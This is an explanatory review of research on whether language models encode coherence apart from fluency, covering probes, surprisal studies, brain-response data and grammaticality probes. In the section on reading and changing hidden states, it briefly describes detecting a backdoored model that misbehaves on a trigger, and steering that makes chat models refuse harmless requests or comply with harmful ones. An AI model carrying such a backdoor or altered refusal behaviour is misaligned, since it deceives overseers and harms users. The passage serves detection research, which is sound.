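# Whether language models represent semantic coherence separately from surface fluency

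## What coherence and fluency are, and what it would take to find them inside a model

A text is coherent when its parts fit together into one consistent interpretation. It is fluent when its wording is well formed and natural, regardless of what it means. The two usually go together, because people who write carefully tend to make sense. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn by predicting how each text continues in enormous collections of human writing, and they now produce prose with very few slips. Researchers want to know whether the models' internal states also carry information about coherence, apart from how polished or probable the wording is. The answer matters to developers because they use models to grade text, and a grader that responded only to fluency would give high marks to well-written nonsense.

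The best-known illustration of the distinction comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky. Chomsky (1957), in *Syntactic Structures*, compared two strings of words:

- Colorless green ideas sleep furiously.
- Furiously sleep ideas green colorless.

Chomsky's strings "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless" are both nonsense, but English speakers can tell at once that only the first is grammatical. They read it aloud with the intonation of a normal sentence, but give each word of the second its own falling tone, as if reading a list. They also remember the first more easily. Chomsky concluded that being grammatical is different from being meaningful and from being statistically close to English. He reasoned that, since presumably no part of either string had ever occurred in English discourse, any statistical model would rule out both as equally remote.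 That reasoning has held up poorly, since most language models give the first string more probability than the second, as Hao (2025) points out in *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success*. The separation of grammar from meaning has held up much better. An ungrammatical sentence can also be perfectly clear, as in another of Chomsky's examples, "The child seems sleeping".

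So the two properties cross, and one sentence can appear in four versions:

| | Coherent | Incoherent |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent | The kettle had boiled dry, so Marta filled it again before making tea. | The staircase had boiled dry, so Marta filled it again before ironing tea. |
| Clumsy | Kettle it had boil dry, so Marta fill again him before make tea. | Staircase it had boil dry, so Marta fill again him before iron tea. |

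Chomsky's first string belongs in the top right cell and its reversal in the bottom right. Most published text belongs in the top left, so ordinary text is poorly suited to testing which of the two properties a model responds to.

### Five terms that come apart

Grammaticality, whether a sentence obeys the rules of its language, is only one part of fluency. "The tea the woman the kettle scalded made was cold" is grammatical but hard to read. Grammaticality also doesn't determine how likely a sentence is to occur. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example "The key to the cabinets are on the table". The verb should be "is", but people often make this mistake when a plural noun comes just before the verb. This ungrammatical sentence is almost certainly more common than a grammatical one about a key too rusty to fit its keyhole.

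Textbooks warn students early not to confuse grammaticality with making sense, and OpenEdMB's *What is grammaticality?* lists this confusion first among those a beginner might fall into. The meaning of a single sentence can go wrong in two ways. Plausibility is how well the event a sentence describes fits what people know of the world. "The surgeon closed the wound with spaghetti" is implausible, though anyone can picture it. A semantic anomaly is a grammatical sentence whose words do not combine into a sensible meaning, such as "The baker bakes sunlight". eCampusOntario's *Chapter 6*, from an open linguistics textbook, gives the example "The book pedalled the bicycle harmoniously" and marks it with a hash sign, keeping the asterisk for ungrammatical sentences.

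The line between implausible and anomalous is disputed. In 1940 Bertrand Russell gave "Quadruplicity drinks procrastination" as an example of a meaningless sentence. W. V. Quine replied that quadruplicity does not drink anything, so the sentence is false. Russell's view makes anomaly different in kind from falsehood. If Quine is right, an anomaly is an extreme case of a false claim about the world, and one might expect a model to represent both in the same way.

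Coherence applies at three scales. Within a sentence, it fails when there is a semantic anomaly. Two neighbouring sentences can be incoherent together even if each is faultless on its own, as in "Marta missed her train. Penguins moult once a year." A whole text can be incoherent even if every neighbouring pair of sentences fits, as in a story where Marta's brother dies on the second page and drives her to the airport on the ninth. Coherence also differs from plausibility. A story about a dragon that folds its wings and lands on a castle roof is coherent, though no such thing has ever happened. "Marta has no siblings. Her brother met her at the station" is incoherent because it describes two ordinary situations that cannot both be true.

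### What a model computes from a text

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for each token that could come next. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the string probability. Since the product is tiny, researchers work with its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

$$\log P(s) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

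Here $w_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $T$ is the number of tokens. The negative of each term is that token's surprisal. If three tokens in a row have probabilities of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.5, the string has a probability of 0.0005 and a log-probability of about −7.6. The middle token, with a surprisal of 4.6, accounts for most of that log-probability. Adding tokens lowers the total, so Wang and colleagues divide the sum by $T$. The result is still a single number, and a rare name, a grammatical error or an odd event can each lower it.

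The internal states are much richer. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers, typically thousands of them) and revises these vectors through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the internals of models, describe each layer as adding to a running total:

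$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

The term $a_\ell$ comes from the attention module, which brings in information from other tokens. The term $m_\ell$ comes from a second module that transforms each position separately. The vector $h_\ell$ is a token's hidden state at layer $\ell$. In models that generate text, information travels only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the hidden state at the last token, usually a full stop, is the one that can reflect an entire sentence. Experimenters often measure the hidden state at that token.

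### Reading hidden states and changing them

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of a text from a hidden state. In the logistic version that Wang and colleagues use, the probability that a text has the property is

$$p(y = 1 \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The experimenter collects hidden states for labelled texts and chooses the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ so that the predictions match the labels, with a penalty on large weights to discourage overfitting. This leaves the language model unchanged. The weights $w$ define a direction in the space of hidden states, and a text scores higher the further its hidden state lies along that direction.

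A difference vector gives a direction with even less machinery. It is the mean hidden state of one class of texts minus the mean of the other:

$$v = \frac{1}{n_{+}} \sum_{i \in \text{coherent}} h_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n_{-}} \sum_{j \in \text{incoherent}} h_j$$

The score of a new text is $h \cdot v$. Researchers often measure how good such scores are with the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen text with the property scores higher than a randomly chosen text without it; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A high AUC can be surprisingly easy to get. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a model with a hidden backdoor, which makes it behave badly only when its input contains a trigger. MacDiarmid and colleagues built a difference vector from generic pairs of prompts in which the model answers yes or no when asked whether it is doing something dangerous.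 The vector picked out the triggered inputs with an AUC above 0.99. MacDiarmid and colleagues themselves noted that the hidden states for triggered and untriggered inputs lay so far apart that many directions would have separated them.

Steering uses a direction $v$ to change the model's behaviour. While the model runs, the experimenter replaces a hidden state $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength, and observes the effect on the output. The experimenter can also remove the direction by subtracting from $h$ its component along $v$. Researchers have used steering to make chat models refuse harmless requests or comply with harmful ones, which is good evidence that the direction affects refusal but weaker evidence about what it represents. Barez and colleagues caution that steering along one direction may change several properties at once, and that a direction found on one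 kind of text may have no effect on another.

Probes and difference vectors both need labels, so they find only what someone has thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second network, trained to reconstruct each hidden state accurately from a few active features out of a very large dictionary. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and try to name it. The hope is to find a feature that means "this does not make sense". Known faults of these dictionaries include features that duplicate one another and narrow features that activate in place of general ones. A feature for nonsense might therefore fail to activate on nonsense about food because a narrower feature activates instead. Barez and colleagues regard probes as the more direct instrument when the property is known in advance, as coherence is.

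### Four tests of a separate representation

With these tools, "the model represents coherence separately from fluency" becomes four claims that evidence can support or undermine one at a time:

- Readout. A probe fitted on some texts recovers coherence from the hidden states of new ones.
- Independence. The probe's reading does not simply follow fluency, string probability or the presence of particular words.
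- Intervention. Changing the hidden states along the probe's direction changes what the model does, in the way the label "coherence" would lead one to expect.
- Verdict. When someone asks the model whether a text makes sense, or has it score the text, its answer depends on this same information.

Philosophers have proposed similar criteria. *Representation in large language models* (2025) credits Harding (2023) with three criteria for saying that a pattern of activity in a model represents a property: the pattern carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) ties the first criterion to probing by requiring enough information for a probe to succeed. The readout and independence tests specify what "carries information" should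 mean here, and the other two tests specify what "uses" should mean. The misrepresentation criterion is more contentious. *Representation in large language models* omits it from its own criteria on the ground that misrepresentation explains nothing by itself. Errors are still useful evidence. If a model calls a garbled story sensible and the probe had also classified the story as coherent, that is some reason to think the model's verdict and the probe's result share a source.

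The independence test needs a pair of texts in which one is more coherent and the other more fluent, such as the clumsy sentence about the kettle and the fluent one about the staircase. A probe that tracks coherence and a probe that tracks fluency must rank these two sentences in opposite orders. Comparing the top left cell of the grid with the bottom right would not separate the probes, because both of them, and string probability, would rank the texts in the same order. If the staircase sentence has the higher string probability, then string probability cannot explain why a probe correctly ranks the kettle sentence as more coherent. Wang and colleagues apply the idea in reverse to check a probe for grammaticality. They run it on pairs of grammatical sentences that differ only in plausibility, which a probe that responds to grammar should be bad at telling apart.

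The main worry with the intervention test is that a large enough push to a model's activations in any direction will garble its output. Garbled output can look as if the intervention had specifically reduced coherence. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) therefore asks for changes in behaviour that fit the hypothesis and that disruption of the network alone could not explain. A null result is also ambiguous. Barez and colleagues note that a model may hold redundant copies of the same information, so its behaviour can survive the removal of one direction even if the model normally relies on it.

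The verdict test is narrower than the intervention test, but it matters more to anyone who relies on models as graders. Steering might make a model write disjointed stories without changing how it grades stories written by others.

### Why a successful probe is not enough

On its own, a probe that works on new texts passes only the readout test. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) attributes this limitation to probing's reliance on a correlation between the model's activity and something upstream of it, in the text or the world. Whether the model uses the information depends on what that activity does downstream. Later layers may never draw on the information that a probe finds at an earlier one.

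*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a clear case of a model containing the right information but giving an output that contradicts it. A linear probe was fitted to the model's final layer, using only trials on which the model had picked the wrong answer from about fifty candidates. The probe recovered the right answer with an accuracy of 0.739, about 37 times chance. Something similar could easily happen with coherence. A judge, meaning a model prompted to score texts, might represent a story's coherence well and still score the story on its prose.

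A probe's direction can also miss the features the model uses to produce its answers. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) takes a probe of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct that predicts whether statements are true and breaks it down into the features of a sparse autoencoder. The features most important for the probe's predictions and those most important for the model's answers overlapped by only about 12%. Switching off features important for both flipped the model's output in up to 27% of cases, compared with 6% for equally large sets of features important only for the probe and 1% for equally large random sets. The probe therefore picked up some features the model uses, along with many it hardly uses.

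A higher probing score does not mean that a property is more important to the model. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) reports that a probe on a speech model identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. These figures have no common scale, and they don't show which property shapes the hidden states more. Similarly, if fluency were easier to decode than coherence, that would not show that a model relies on it more. Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed properties and measured the damage, and concluded that probing accuracy does not correlate with a property's importance to the task, according to *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026).

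### Controls against false success

A probe can pass even the readout test by accident. If the incoherent sentences in an experiment mention sunlight, ironing and staircases more often than the coherent ones do, a probe could score well by recognising those words. Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) make the same complaint about grammar test sets in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, saying that neural networks are notoriously good at exploiting regularities that the designers left in by mistake.

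The simplest protection is to hold out whole item families. All versions of the kettle sentence form one family, which goes entirely into either the training set or the test set. If the experimenter splits the sentences at random, the probe may be tested on a near copy of a sentence it was trained on. A stricter split also separates the verbs or the types of anomaly, so that a probe trained on impossible actions, for example, is tested on impossible materials.

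A probe can reach high accuracy by memorising which word is which, as *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) points out. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks to measure this. Each word type gets a random label, and the experimenter fits a probe to these labels exactly as to the real ones. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. A probe with 90% on the real labels and 85% on the random ones has a selectivity of 5 points, so its 90% is weak evidence that the model represents the property. For properties of whole sentences, the experimenter can instead shuffle the labels across sentences. Accuracy on held-out families should then fall to chance, and if it does not, something has leaked between the training and held-out sets.

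A word-count baseline is the same kind of classifier as the probe, but its input is a count of the words in each text instead of the language model's hidden states. If it matches the probe, the experiment gives no evidence that the hidden states encode anything beyond vocabulary. Sentence length and string probability can also serve as baselines, and a probe for coherence should beat them on the cells of the grid where they predict the wrong label.

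The probe should be simple, because a more flexible classifier can compute a property from scraps of evidence that the model never combined. The probe's success would then come from the classifier rather than the model. Barez and colleagues cite an extreme case, a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues that a sufficiently complex mapping can match a network with random weights to any algorithm the experimenter chooses. Fitting the same probe to an untrained copy of the model is an easy check, since training on text can't explain anything the probe detects there.

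## What sentence probability can and cannot tell apart

If a language model seems to respond to nonsense, the simplest explanation is that nonsense is improbable. String probability does respond to sense, but grammar, word choice and length affect it too, and an example with invented probabilities shows how these effects can conflict. Each figure is the probability of a word given the words before it:

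| | | | | | | Whole sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 0.1 | dogs 0.002 | is 0.005 | in 0.1 | the 0.5 | garden 0.02 | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| The 0.1 | walruses 0.00001 | are 0.2 | in 0.1 | the 0.5 | piano 0.00002 | 2 × 10⁻¹³ |

"The dogs is in the garden" is ungrammatical, yet it is 5,000 times as probable as the grammatical sentence "The walruses are in the piano" (the log-probabilities are −20.7 and −29.2). If "are" has a probability of 0.2 after "The dogs", as it does after "The walruses", correcting the verb makes the first sentence 40 times as probable. But "walruses" is 200 times less probable than "dogs", mostly because people seldom write about walruses, and "piano" is 1,000 times less probable than "garden", mostly because animals are seldom found in pianos. Someone who saw only the totals could not tell whether a sentence was improbable because of a rare word, an odd event or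 a faulty verb.

### Why matched pairs work and thresholds fail

Real models show the same conflict. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, report that GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge". People on Earth rarely have reason to mention several moons. To explain such cases, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues treat each sentence as the product of a message $m$, which is what the writer wants to convey, and a variable $g$, which is 1 if the writer follows the grammar and 0 if the writer makes an error:

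$$P(s) = \sum_{m,\,g} P(s \mid m, g)\, P(g \mid m)\, P(m)$$

Suppose that writers make an error with a small probability $\varepsilon$, and that there are $K$ different errors they could make. A grammatical sentence $s$ then has a probability of about $(1-\varepsilon)P(m)$. A version $s'$ with one error has a probability of about $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)P(m)/K$. Subtracting the logarithms gives

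$$\log P(s) - \log P(s') \approx \log \frac{K}{\varepsilon}$$

When the two sentences in a minimal pair convey the same message, the difference in their log-probabilities depends only on the error, however strange the message is. If the sentences convey different messages, it also depends on the probability of each message, $P(m)$, which can easily outweigh the effect of the error.

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues tested this account on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. As the account predicts, the log-probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were correlated, and the correlation generally weakened as the sentences differed more in meaning. In English, GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in about 80% of minimal pairs. When the researchers pooled all the sentences instead of comparing them in pairs, no probability-based score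 separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences with an AUC above 0.75.

Some of those scores included corrections for length and word frequency. The syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR, makes both corrections:

$$\text{SLOR}(s) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}) - \log p(w_t)\big]$$

Subtracting $\log p(w_t)$, a word's log-probability regardless of context, removes most of the penalty for "walruses". It does much less for "piano", a common word that is unlikely in that position. SLOR and the average log-probability per token did somewhat better than the other scores, but the two groups of sentences still overlapped heavily. No threshold on uncorrected probability could separate all grammatical strings from ungrammatical ones. Grammatical sentences can be arbitrarily long, so infinitely many of them are less probable than any given ungrammatical string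 to which the model assigns a probability above zero.

Chomsky's two strings make a better comparison than most because they contain the same five words, and so match in length and word frequency. Pereira (2000), in *Formal grammar and information theory*, tested them on a very simple model that predicted each word from the previous one using 16 hidden word classes. After training on newspaper text, the model gave "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" about 200,000 times the probability of the reversed string. The classes let the model generalise to word pairs absent from its training data. A model based on the probabilities of three-word sequences gives a factor of only about 38, according to Sprouse et al.

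Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*, used Chomsky's idea in a large test. They replaced the content words in real sentences with random ones of the same grammatical form, producing strings such as "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". They then checked whether a recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, gave the correct singular or plural form a higher probability than the wrong one. In Italian, the network's accuracy fell from 92.1% on the original sentences to 85.5% on the nonsense, while Italian speakers' accuracy fell from 94.5% to 88.4%. In English, the network's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 74.1%. Grammar thus affects a model's probabilities even in nonsense, but both networks and people choose the correct form less often when the sentence makes no sense.

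### Two brain responses and one surprisal

The N400 is a negative deflection in the brain's electrical activity that peaks roughly 400 milliseconds after a word or another meaningful stimulus. It varies with the word's frequency, predictability and fit with its context, according to *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks*. The P600 is a later, positive deflection at around 600 milliseconds. *Decomposition of surprisal* (2024) models a 2021 experiment by Ryskin and colleagues in which semantic violations produced an N400, grammatical violations produced a P600, and semantic violations that a reader could easily repair produced both.

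Other results blur this apparent division between a brain signal for sense, the N400, and one for grammar, the P600. *Shades of Zero* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) describes an experiment by Paczynski and Kuperberg in which people read about a concert. Readers showed an N400 but no P600 when "the bass was strummed by the drummer", which only violates what we expect of drummers. They showed both when it was strummed "by the drum", even though the sentence was grammatical. Other experiments have found similar brain activity for violations of world knowledge and for semantic anomalies. The recordings therefore don't settle whether anomaly differs in kind from falsehood, the question that divided Russell and Quine.

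Surprisal predicts the size of the N400 fairly well. In *How well does surprisal explain N400 amplitude under different experimental conditions?* (2020), two recurrent networks assigned higher surprisal to atypical words than to typical ones, and to anomalous endings than to sensible ones, in line with the human N400. Michaelov, Bardolph and colleagues (2024) found in *Strong Prediction* that surprisal from GPT-3, a much larger model, also accounted for several N400 effects. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Contextual Probability and N400 Amplitude* relates the N400 more precisely to surprisal raised to the power of 0.6. In 27 of 30 combinations of model and dataset, this quantity explained everything that surprisal and raw probability explained together. With this exponent, doubling a word's surprisal increases its predicted effect on the N400 by only about half.

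The P600 is harder to interpret, and two models explain it differently. *A unified information-theoretic model of EEG signatures of human language processing* (2022) divides surprisal into two parts. In this model, readers first form a quick interpretation, which may silently correct the text. The surprisal of that interpretation determines the N400, and the discrepancy between it and the words on the page determines the P600. *Neurobehavioral Correlates of Surprisal in Language Comprehension* instead links the N400 to retrieving a word's meaning and the P600 to fitting that meaning into the sentence. Its model also links surprisal to the P600, but calculates surprisal from the likelihood of an interpretation rather than the probability of the next word.

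Surprisal differs most clearly from human readers' responses on role reversals, such as "The manager remembered which waiter the diner had served", where the words are related but the diner and the waiter have swapped roles. In experiments by Chow and colleagues (2016), these reversals produced a P600 but not the N400 expected for such an unlikely verb. Other participants, asked to complete the sentences, supplied the verb far less often after the reversed version than after the normal one, so people do find it unlikely. GPT-2 tends to give the reversed verb too little surprisal, according to *Decomposition of surprisal*, plausibly because "waiter" and "diner" both make "served" likely in either order.

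A result from German also suggests that next-word probability misses something about who does what to whom. *Surprisal From Language Models Can Predict ERPs in Processing Predicate-Argument Structures* found a modest improvement in predicting the N400 after adding a preference for reading the first noun as the one who acts. This preference had about one-sixth the effect of surprisal.

### From the improbable to the inconceivable

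*Shades of Zero* examines the boundary between implausible events and semantic anomalies. Hu, Sosa and Ullman wrote 70 phrases such as "chilling a drink using" and gave each four endings. A probable ending is expected, and an improbable one is unconventional but physically possible. An impossible ending breaks the laws of nature but describes an event one can imagine in a story. An inconceivable ending is a semantic anomaly because it puts an abstract noun where the phrase needs a physical thing.

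| Category | "Chilling a drink using …" | Participants' labels that matched | Mean likelihood rating (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | ice | 96% | 92.2 |
| Improbable | snow | 55% | 45.6 |
| Impossible | fire | 63% | 5.0 |
| Inconceivable | yesterday | 83% | 4.2 |

In the first experiment, 149 people sorted the phrases into probable, improbable, impossible and "nonsense", a plainer word for inconceivable. Most disagreements were between neighbouring categories. Participants called 24% of the impossible events nonsense and 16% of the inconceivable ones impossible. In the second, 50 people used a slider to rate how likely someone was to do each thing. They put impossible and inconceivable events at the bottom of the scale, and the two sets of ratings were statistically indistinguishable. People can therefore tell nonsense from impossibility even when they consider both equally unlikely,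 so they must be using something other than perceived likelihood. A model must do much the same to pass the independence test.

In the third experiment, Hu, Sosa and Ullman measured the average surprisal per token of each ending in three versions of GPT-2 and two of Llama-3, with up to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They also added a fifth, ungrammatical kind of ending, such as "chilling a drink using onto". In all five models, average surprisal rose from probable to improbable, impossible, inconceivable and ungrammatical endings. Each increase remained after they corrected for how often the endings occur in a collection of 2.6 trillion tokens. The inconceivable endings were more common there than the possible and impossible ones, which should have lowered their surprisal. A model that only counted word sequences in that collection did not separate the four main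 categories.

Model probabilities distinguish impossible events from inconceivable ones, at least on average, and they begin to do so fairly early in training. Across ten training snapshots of OLMo-7B, the probabilities first separated ungrammatical endings from the others, then impossible events from inconceivable ones, and later improbable events from impossible ones.

This is good evidence that probability is sensitive to sense, but it has limits. The inconceivable endings all put an abstract noun where a physical object belongs, and a model could give such nouns a low probability there without representing anything else about the event. Hu, Sosa and Ullman acknowledge that they tested only this form of inconceivability. They also point out that "washing your hair with applause" might be read as a metaphor, and a string's probability can't be restricted to the literal reading. Surprisal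 also varied widely among the impossible and inconceivable phrases, whereas people's ratings of them were nearly all close to zero.

Hu, Sosa and Ullman think their results best fit the view that people and models make the distinction differently. People may encounter something like a type error, the failure that occurs when a computer program tries to take the square root of the word "dog". The models may need only the statistics of language, which happen to give the two categories different probabilities. The experiments don't rule out other explanations, including that people rank inconceivable events by degree when asked to compare them.

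### When nonsense is on topic

In other tests, sentence probability separates strange sentences from senseless ones much less reliably. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) compared sentences with their role reversals in five models released between 2018 and 2023. In pairs of possible and impossible events, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", the models scored the possible event higher 93% to 98% of the time. They scored the likely event higher only 74% to 84% of the time in pairs of likely and unlikely events, such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny". Human plausibility ratings gave the expected order in 100% of the first kind of pair and 95% of the second.

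Hu, Sosa and Ullman suggest that the models they tested did better with improbable events because their test items depend on physical facts. By contrast, whether a boy could tutor a nanny depends on social facts that a little context could change. Larger models also did better in Kauf and colleagues' test, though the largest, with 30 billion parameters, still did worse than people.

The individual scores are more informative than the comparisons. Swapping the nouns in "The teacher bought the laptop" makes the sentence implausible but keeps every word. Kauf and colleagues compared the plausible and implausible versions of such sentences about a person and an object. People's ratings of the two versions correlated at −0.29, while the models' scores correlated at 0.57 to 0.95, so a sentence's score depended more on which words it contained than on who did what. For sentences with the same meaning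 but different words, such as "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The instructor purchased the computer," people's ratings correlated at 0.90 and the models' scores at only 0.27 to 0.56.

A model can also get the right answer because the words in a sensible sentence tend to belong to the same topic. Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, separated topic from sense with sets of endings such as these for "The cure for the disease was discovered by the …":

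| Ending | Could it happen? | Related to the topic? |
|---|---|---|
| doctor | yes, and it is typical | yes |
| patient | yes, but it is unusual | yes |
| guest | yes, but it is unusual | no |
| medication | no | yes |
| stamp | no | no |

The models did well at choosing between "doctor" and "stamp" as the ending of a sentence about who discovered a cure. The hardest pairs set an unrelated but possible ending, like "guest", against a related but impossible one, like "medication". A guest discovering a cure is unexpected but coherent, while a medication discovering one is a semantic anomaly. On these pairs, every model that Michaelov and colleagues tested, including versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2, performed at or below chance, so choosing the more probable sentence would pick the anomalous one at least half of the time. Results in Mandarin followed almost the same pattern.

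Michaelov and colleagues followed ten Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, through training. The models generally improved on the easier comparisons, but no model of any size rose above chance on the hardest one at any stage. The test sets are small, with 154 English and 57 Mandarin pairs, and every impossible sentence puts an inanimate thing in a role that needs a living one. They still show that a high score on ordinary pairs can depend heavily on topic.

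They also make the gap between improbable and impossible events in *Shades of Zero* somewhat harder to interpret, because that paper did not control for topic. An air fryer, the improbable place to bake a cake, has more to do with baking than a rainbow has to do with washing hair. But topic can't explain the whole gap, since a freezer, the impossible place to bake a cake, also belongs in a kitchen.

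### The same score for different faults

Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, compared the effects of bad grammar and odd meaning on surprisal. They took 50 ordinary sentences, such as "John was craving a glass of cold water", and changed the last words in four ways. "Water cold" breaks English word order. "Cold tears" is grammatical and drinkable but an odd thing to crave, and "cold laptops" is semantically anomalous. "Cold beer" served as a control. If low probability specifically indicated bad grammar, "water cold" should have raised surprisal the most.

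In all eight models tested, which had between one and 32 billion parameters, anomalies like "cold laptops" raised surprisal significantly more than the grammatical errors did. Peculiar endings like "cold tears" raised it about as much as the errors in seven of the models and more in the eighth. Differences in word frequency did not explain this. Leivada and colleagues compare surprisal to a look of disgust at dinner, which shows that something is wrong with the food but not whether it has too much salt or too much oregano.

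In *Shades of Zero*, by contrast, the ungrammatical endings had the highest surprisal. The results probably differ because the two experiments broke the grammar in different ways. "Water cold" only swaps the original words, whereas "chilling a drink using onto" introduces a very unexpected word. Depending on the examples an experimenter chooses, either bad grammar or bad sense can be more surprising, so neither has a characteristic level of surprisal.

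Leivada and colleagues conclude that differences in probability, even within minimal pairs, are not a reliable guide to what a model has learned about grammar. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues accept that the scores overlap but defend minimal pairs, because matching the messages removes the main source of confusion. The algebra supports them if the match is close. Matched pairs can also show that a model's probabilities respond to coherence, if the two sentences differ only in coherence. But the design works only because the experimenter already knows what differs between the sentences. It doesn't help someone with a single improbable text work out what, if anything, is wrong with it, which is usually the position of a judge scoring an essay or a story.

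Sentence probability is therefore sensitive to whether a text makes sense, but it does not show why a text is unlikely. The model's hidden states could still distinguish these causes, even though its output probability does not. Kauf and colleagues trained linear probes that distinguished plausible from implausible sentences using hidden states from the middle and later layers. The probes detected impossible events more easily than unlikely ones, and a probe trained on impossible events was less accurate on unlikely ones. Such directions in the hidden states, some of which outperform string probability, are a more promising place to look for coherence.

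## An internal direction for grammaticality

Grammar, topic and rare words all affect the probability a language model assigns to a sentence, but grammar could have a separate direction in the model's hidden states. Grammaticality is the easiest part of fluency to look for, because linguists have labelled large collections of sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. In 2026, two teams reported finding a grammaticality direction, using different probes and different kinds of ungrammatical sentences.

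### Learning from spoiled sentences

Wang and colleagues trained their probe on errors that they produced automatically. They took 50,000 sentences from the Wall Street Journal and Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books, and spoiled each one in one of three ways. Starting from "The kettle had boiled dry, so Marta filled it again", the three methods might give:

- Insertion of one to five random words: "The kettle had senator boiled dry, so Marta filled it again."
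- Deletion of one to five words: "The had boiled dry, so filled it again."
- Shuffling of five neighbouring words: "Boiled the dry had kettle, so Marta filled it again."

The originals counted as grammatical and the spoiled versions as ungrammatical. These labels are approximate, since deleting an adjective often leaves a sentence grammatical and some of the originals contain mistakes. To check them, Wang and colleagues had the language model Claude Opus 4.6 judge 5,000 sentences of each kind. It judged about 94% of the originals and 6% of the spoiled versions to be grammatical.

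Because the probe was trained on automatically generated errors, it can be tested on sentences that linguists have labelled by hand. The generated errors look little like the errors in those sentences, so a probe that had only learned the quirks of its training set should fail the test. But a stray "senator" damages a sentence's meaning as well as its grammar. The probe was therefore learning to tell fluent, coherent sentences from clumsy, less coherent ones, and only its performance on other sentences could show which of the two properties it had picked up.

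The experiment used six base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. They came from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families and had between one and nine billion parameters. Wang and colleagues fitted a logistic probe to the last token's hidden state at each layer and kept the layer whose probe did best on spoiled sentences held out from training. That layer was between about a third and two-thirds of the way through each model.

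They then tested the probe on three English benchmarks without any further training. BLiMP has 67,000 minimal pairs covering 67 kinds of grammatical contrast, such as "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself". In CoLA and SyntaxGym, each sentence has its own label. The table compares the probe with average log-probability per token, for the models where the probe did best and worst on BLiMP. Where a cell has two figures, they are the ends of a 95% confidence interval.

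| Test | Gemma-2-9B, probe | Gemma-2-9B, probability | OLMo-3-7B, probe | OLMo-3-7B, probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, share of pairs correct | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.80–0.81 | 0.79–0.80 |
| BLiMP, AUC | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.71–0.72 | 0.61–0.62 |
| CoLA, AUC | 0.79–0.81 | 0.62–0.65 | 0.74–0.76 | 0.68–0.70 |
| SyntaxGym, AUC | 0.67–0.71 | 0.49–0.54 | 0.55–0.60 | 0.52–0.56 |

The probe's advantage over probability on BLiMP was larger when Wang and colleagues pooled the sentences than when they compared them in pairs. This is expected, since probability works best when two sentences convey the same message. On some kinds of pair, probability beat the probe. For ellipsis, where a sentence omits words that the reader can fill in, probability was correct on 82% to 89% of pairs, depending on the model, compared with 71% to 78% for the probe. Probability was also slightly better at matching pronouns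 like "themselves" to their nouns, with 98% or 99% correct compared with 90% to 98%. With the sentences pooled, the probe did at least as well as probability on both.

### Grammar or sense?

Wang and colleagues also ran the probe on the plausibility pairs from Kauf and colleagues' study to test whether it had learned sense rather than grammaticality. Both sentences in these pairs are grammatical, as in "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". The result reversed, and the probe did substantially worse than probability. If the probe had mainly been detecting damaged meaning, it should have done well. But a probe can do worse than probability and still beat chance, so this one may respond to sense a little.

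Wang and colleagues also trained probes on BLiMP and tested them on the spoiled sentences, where the probes reached an AUC of 0.97 or 0.98. This result gives further support because most BLiMP pairs change the grammar but not the message, so the probes could have learned little about meaning. Probes trained on the spoiled sentences and tested on BLiMP reached an AUC of at most 0.79, so the random errors are evidently much easier to detect than those in BLiMP.

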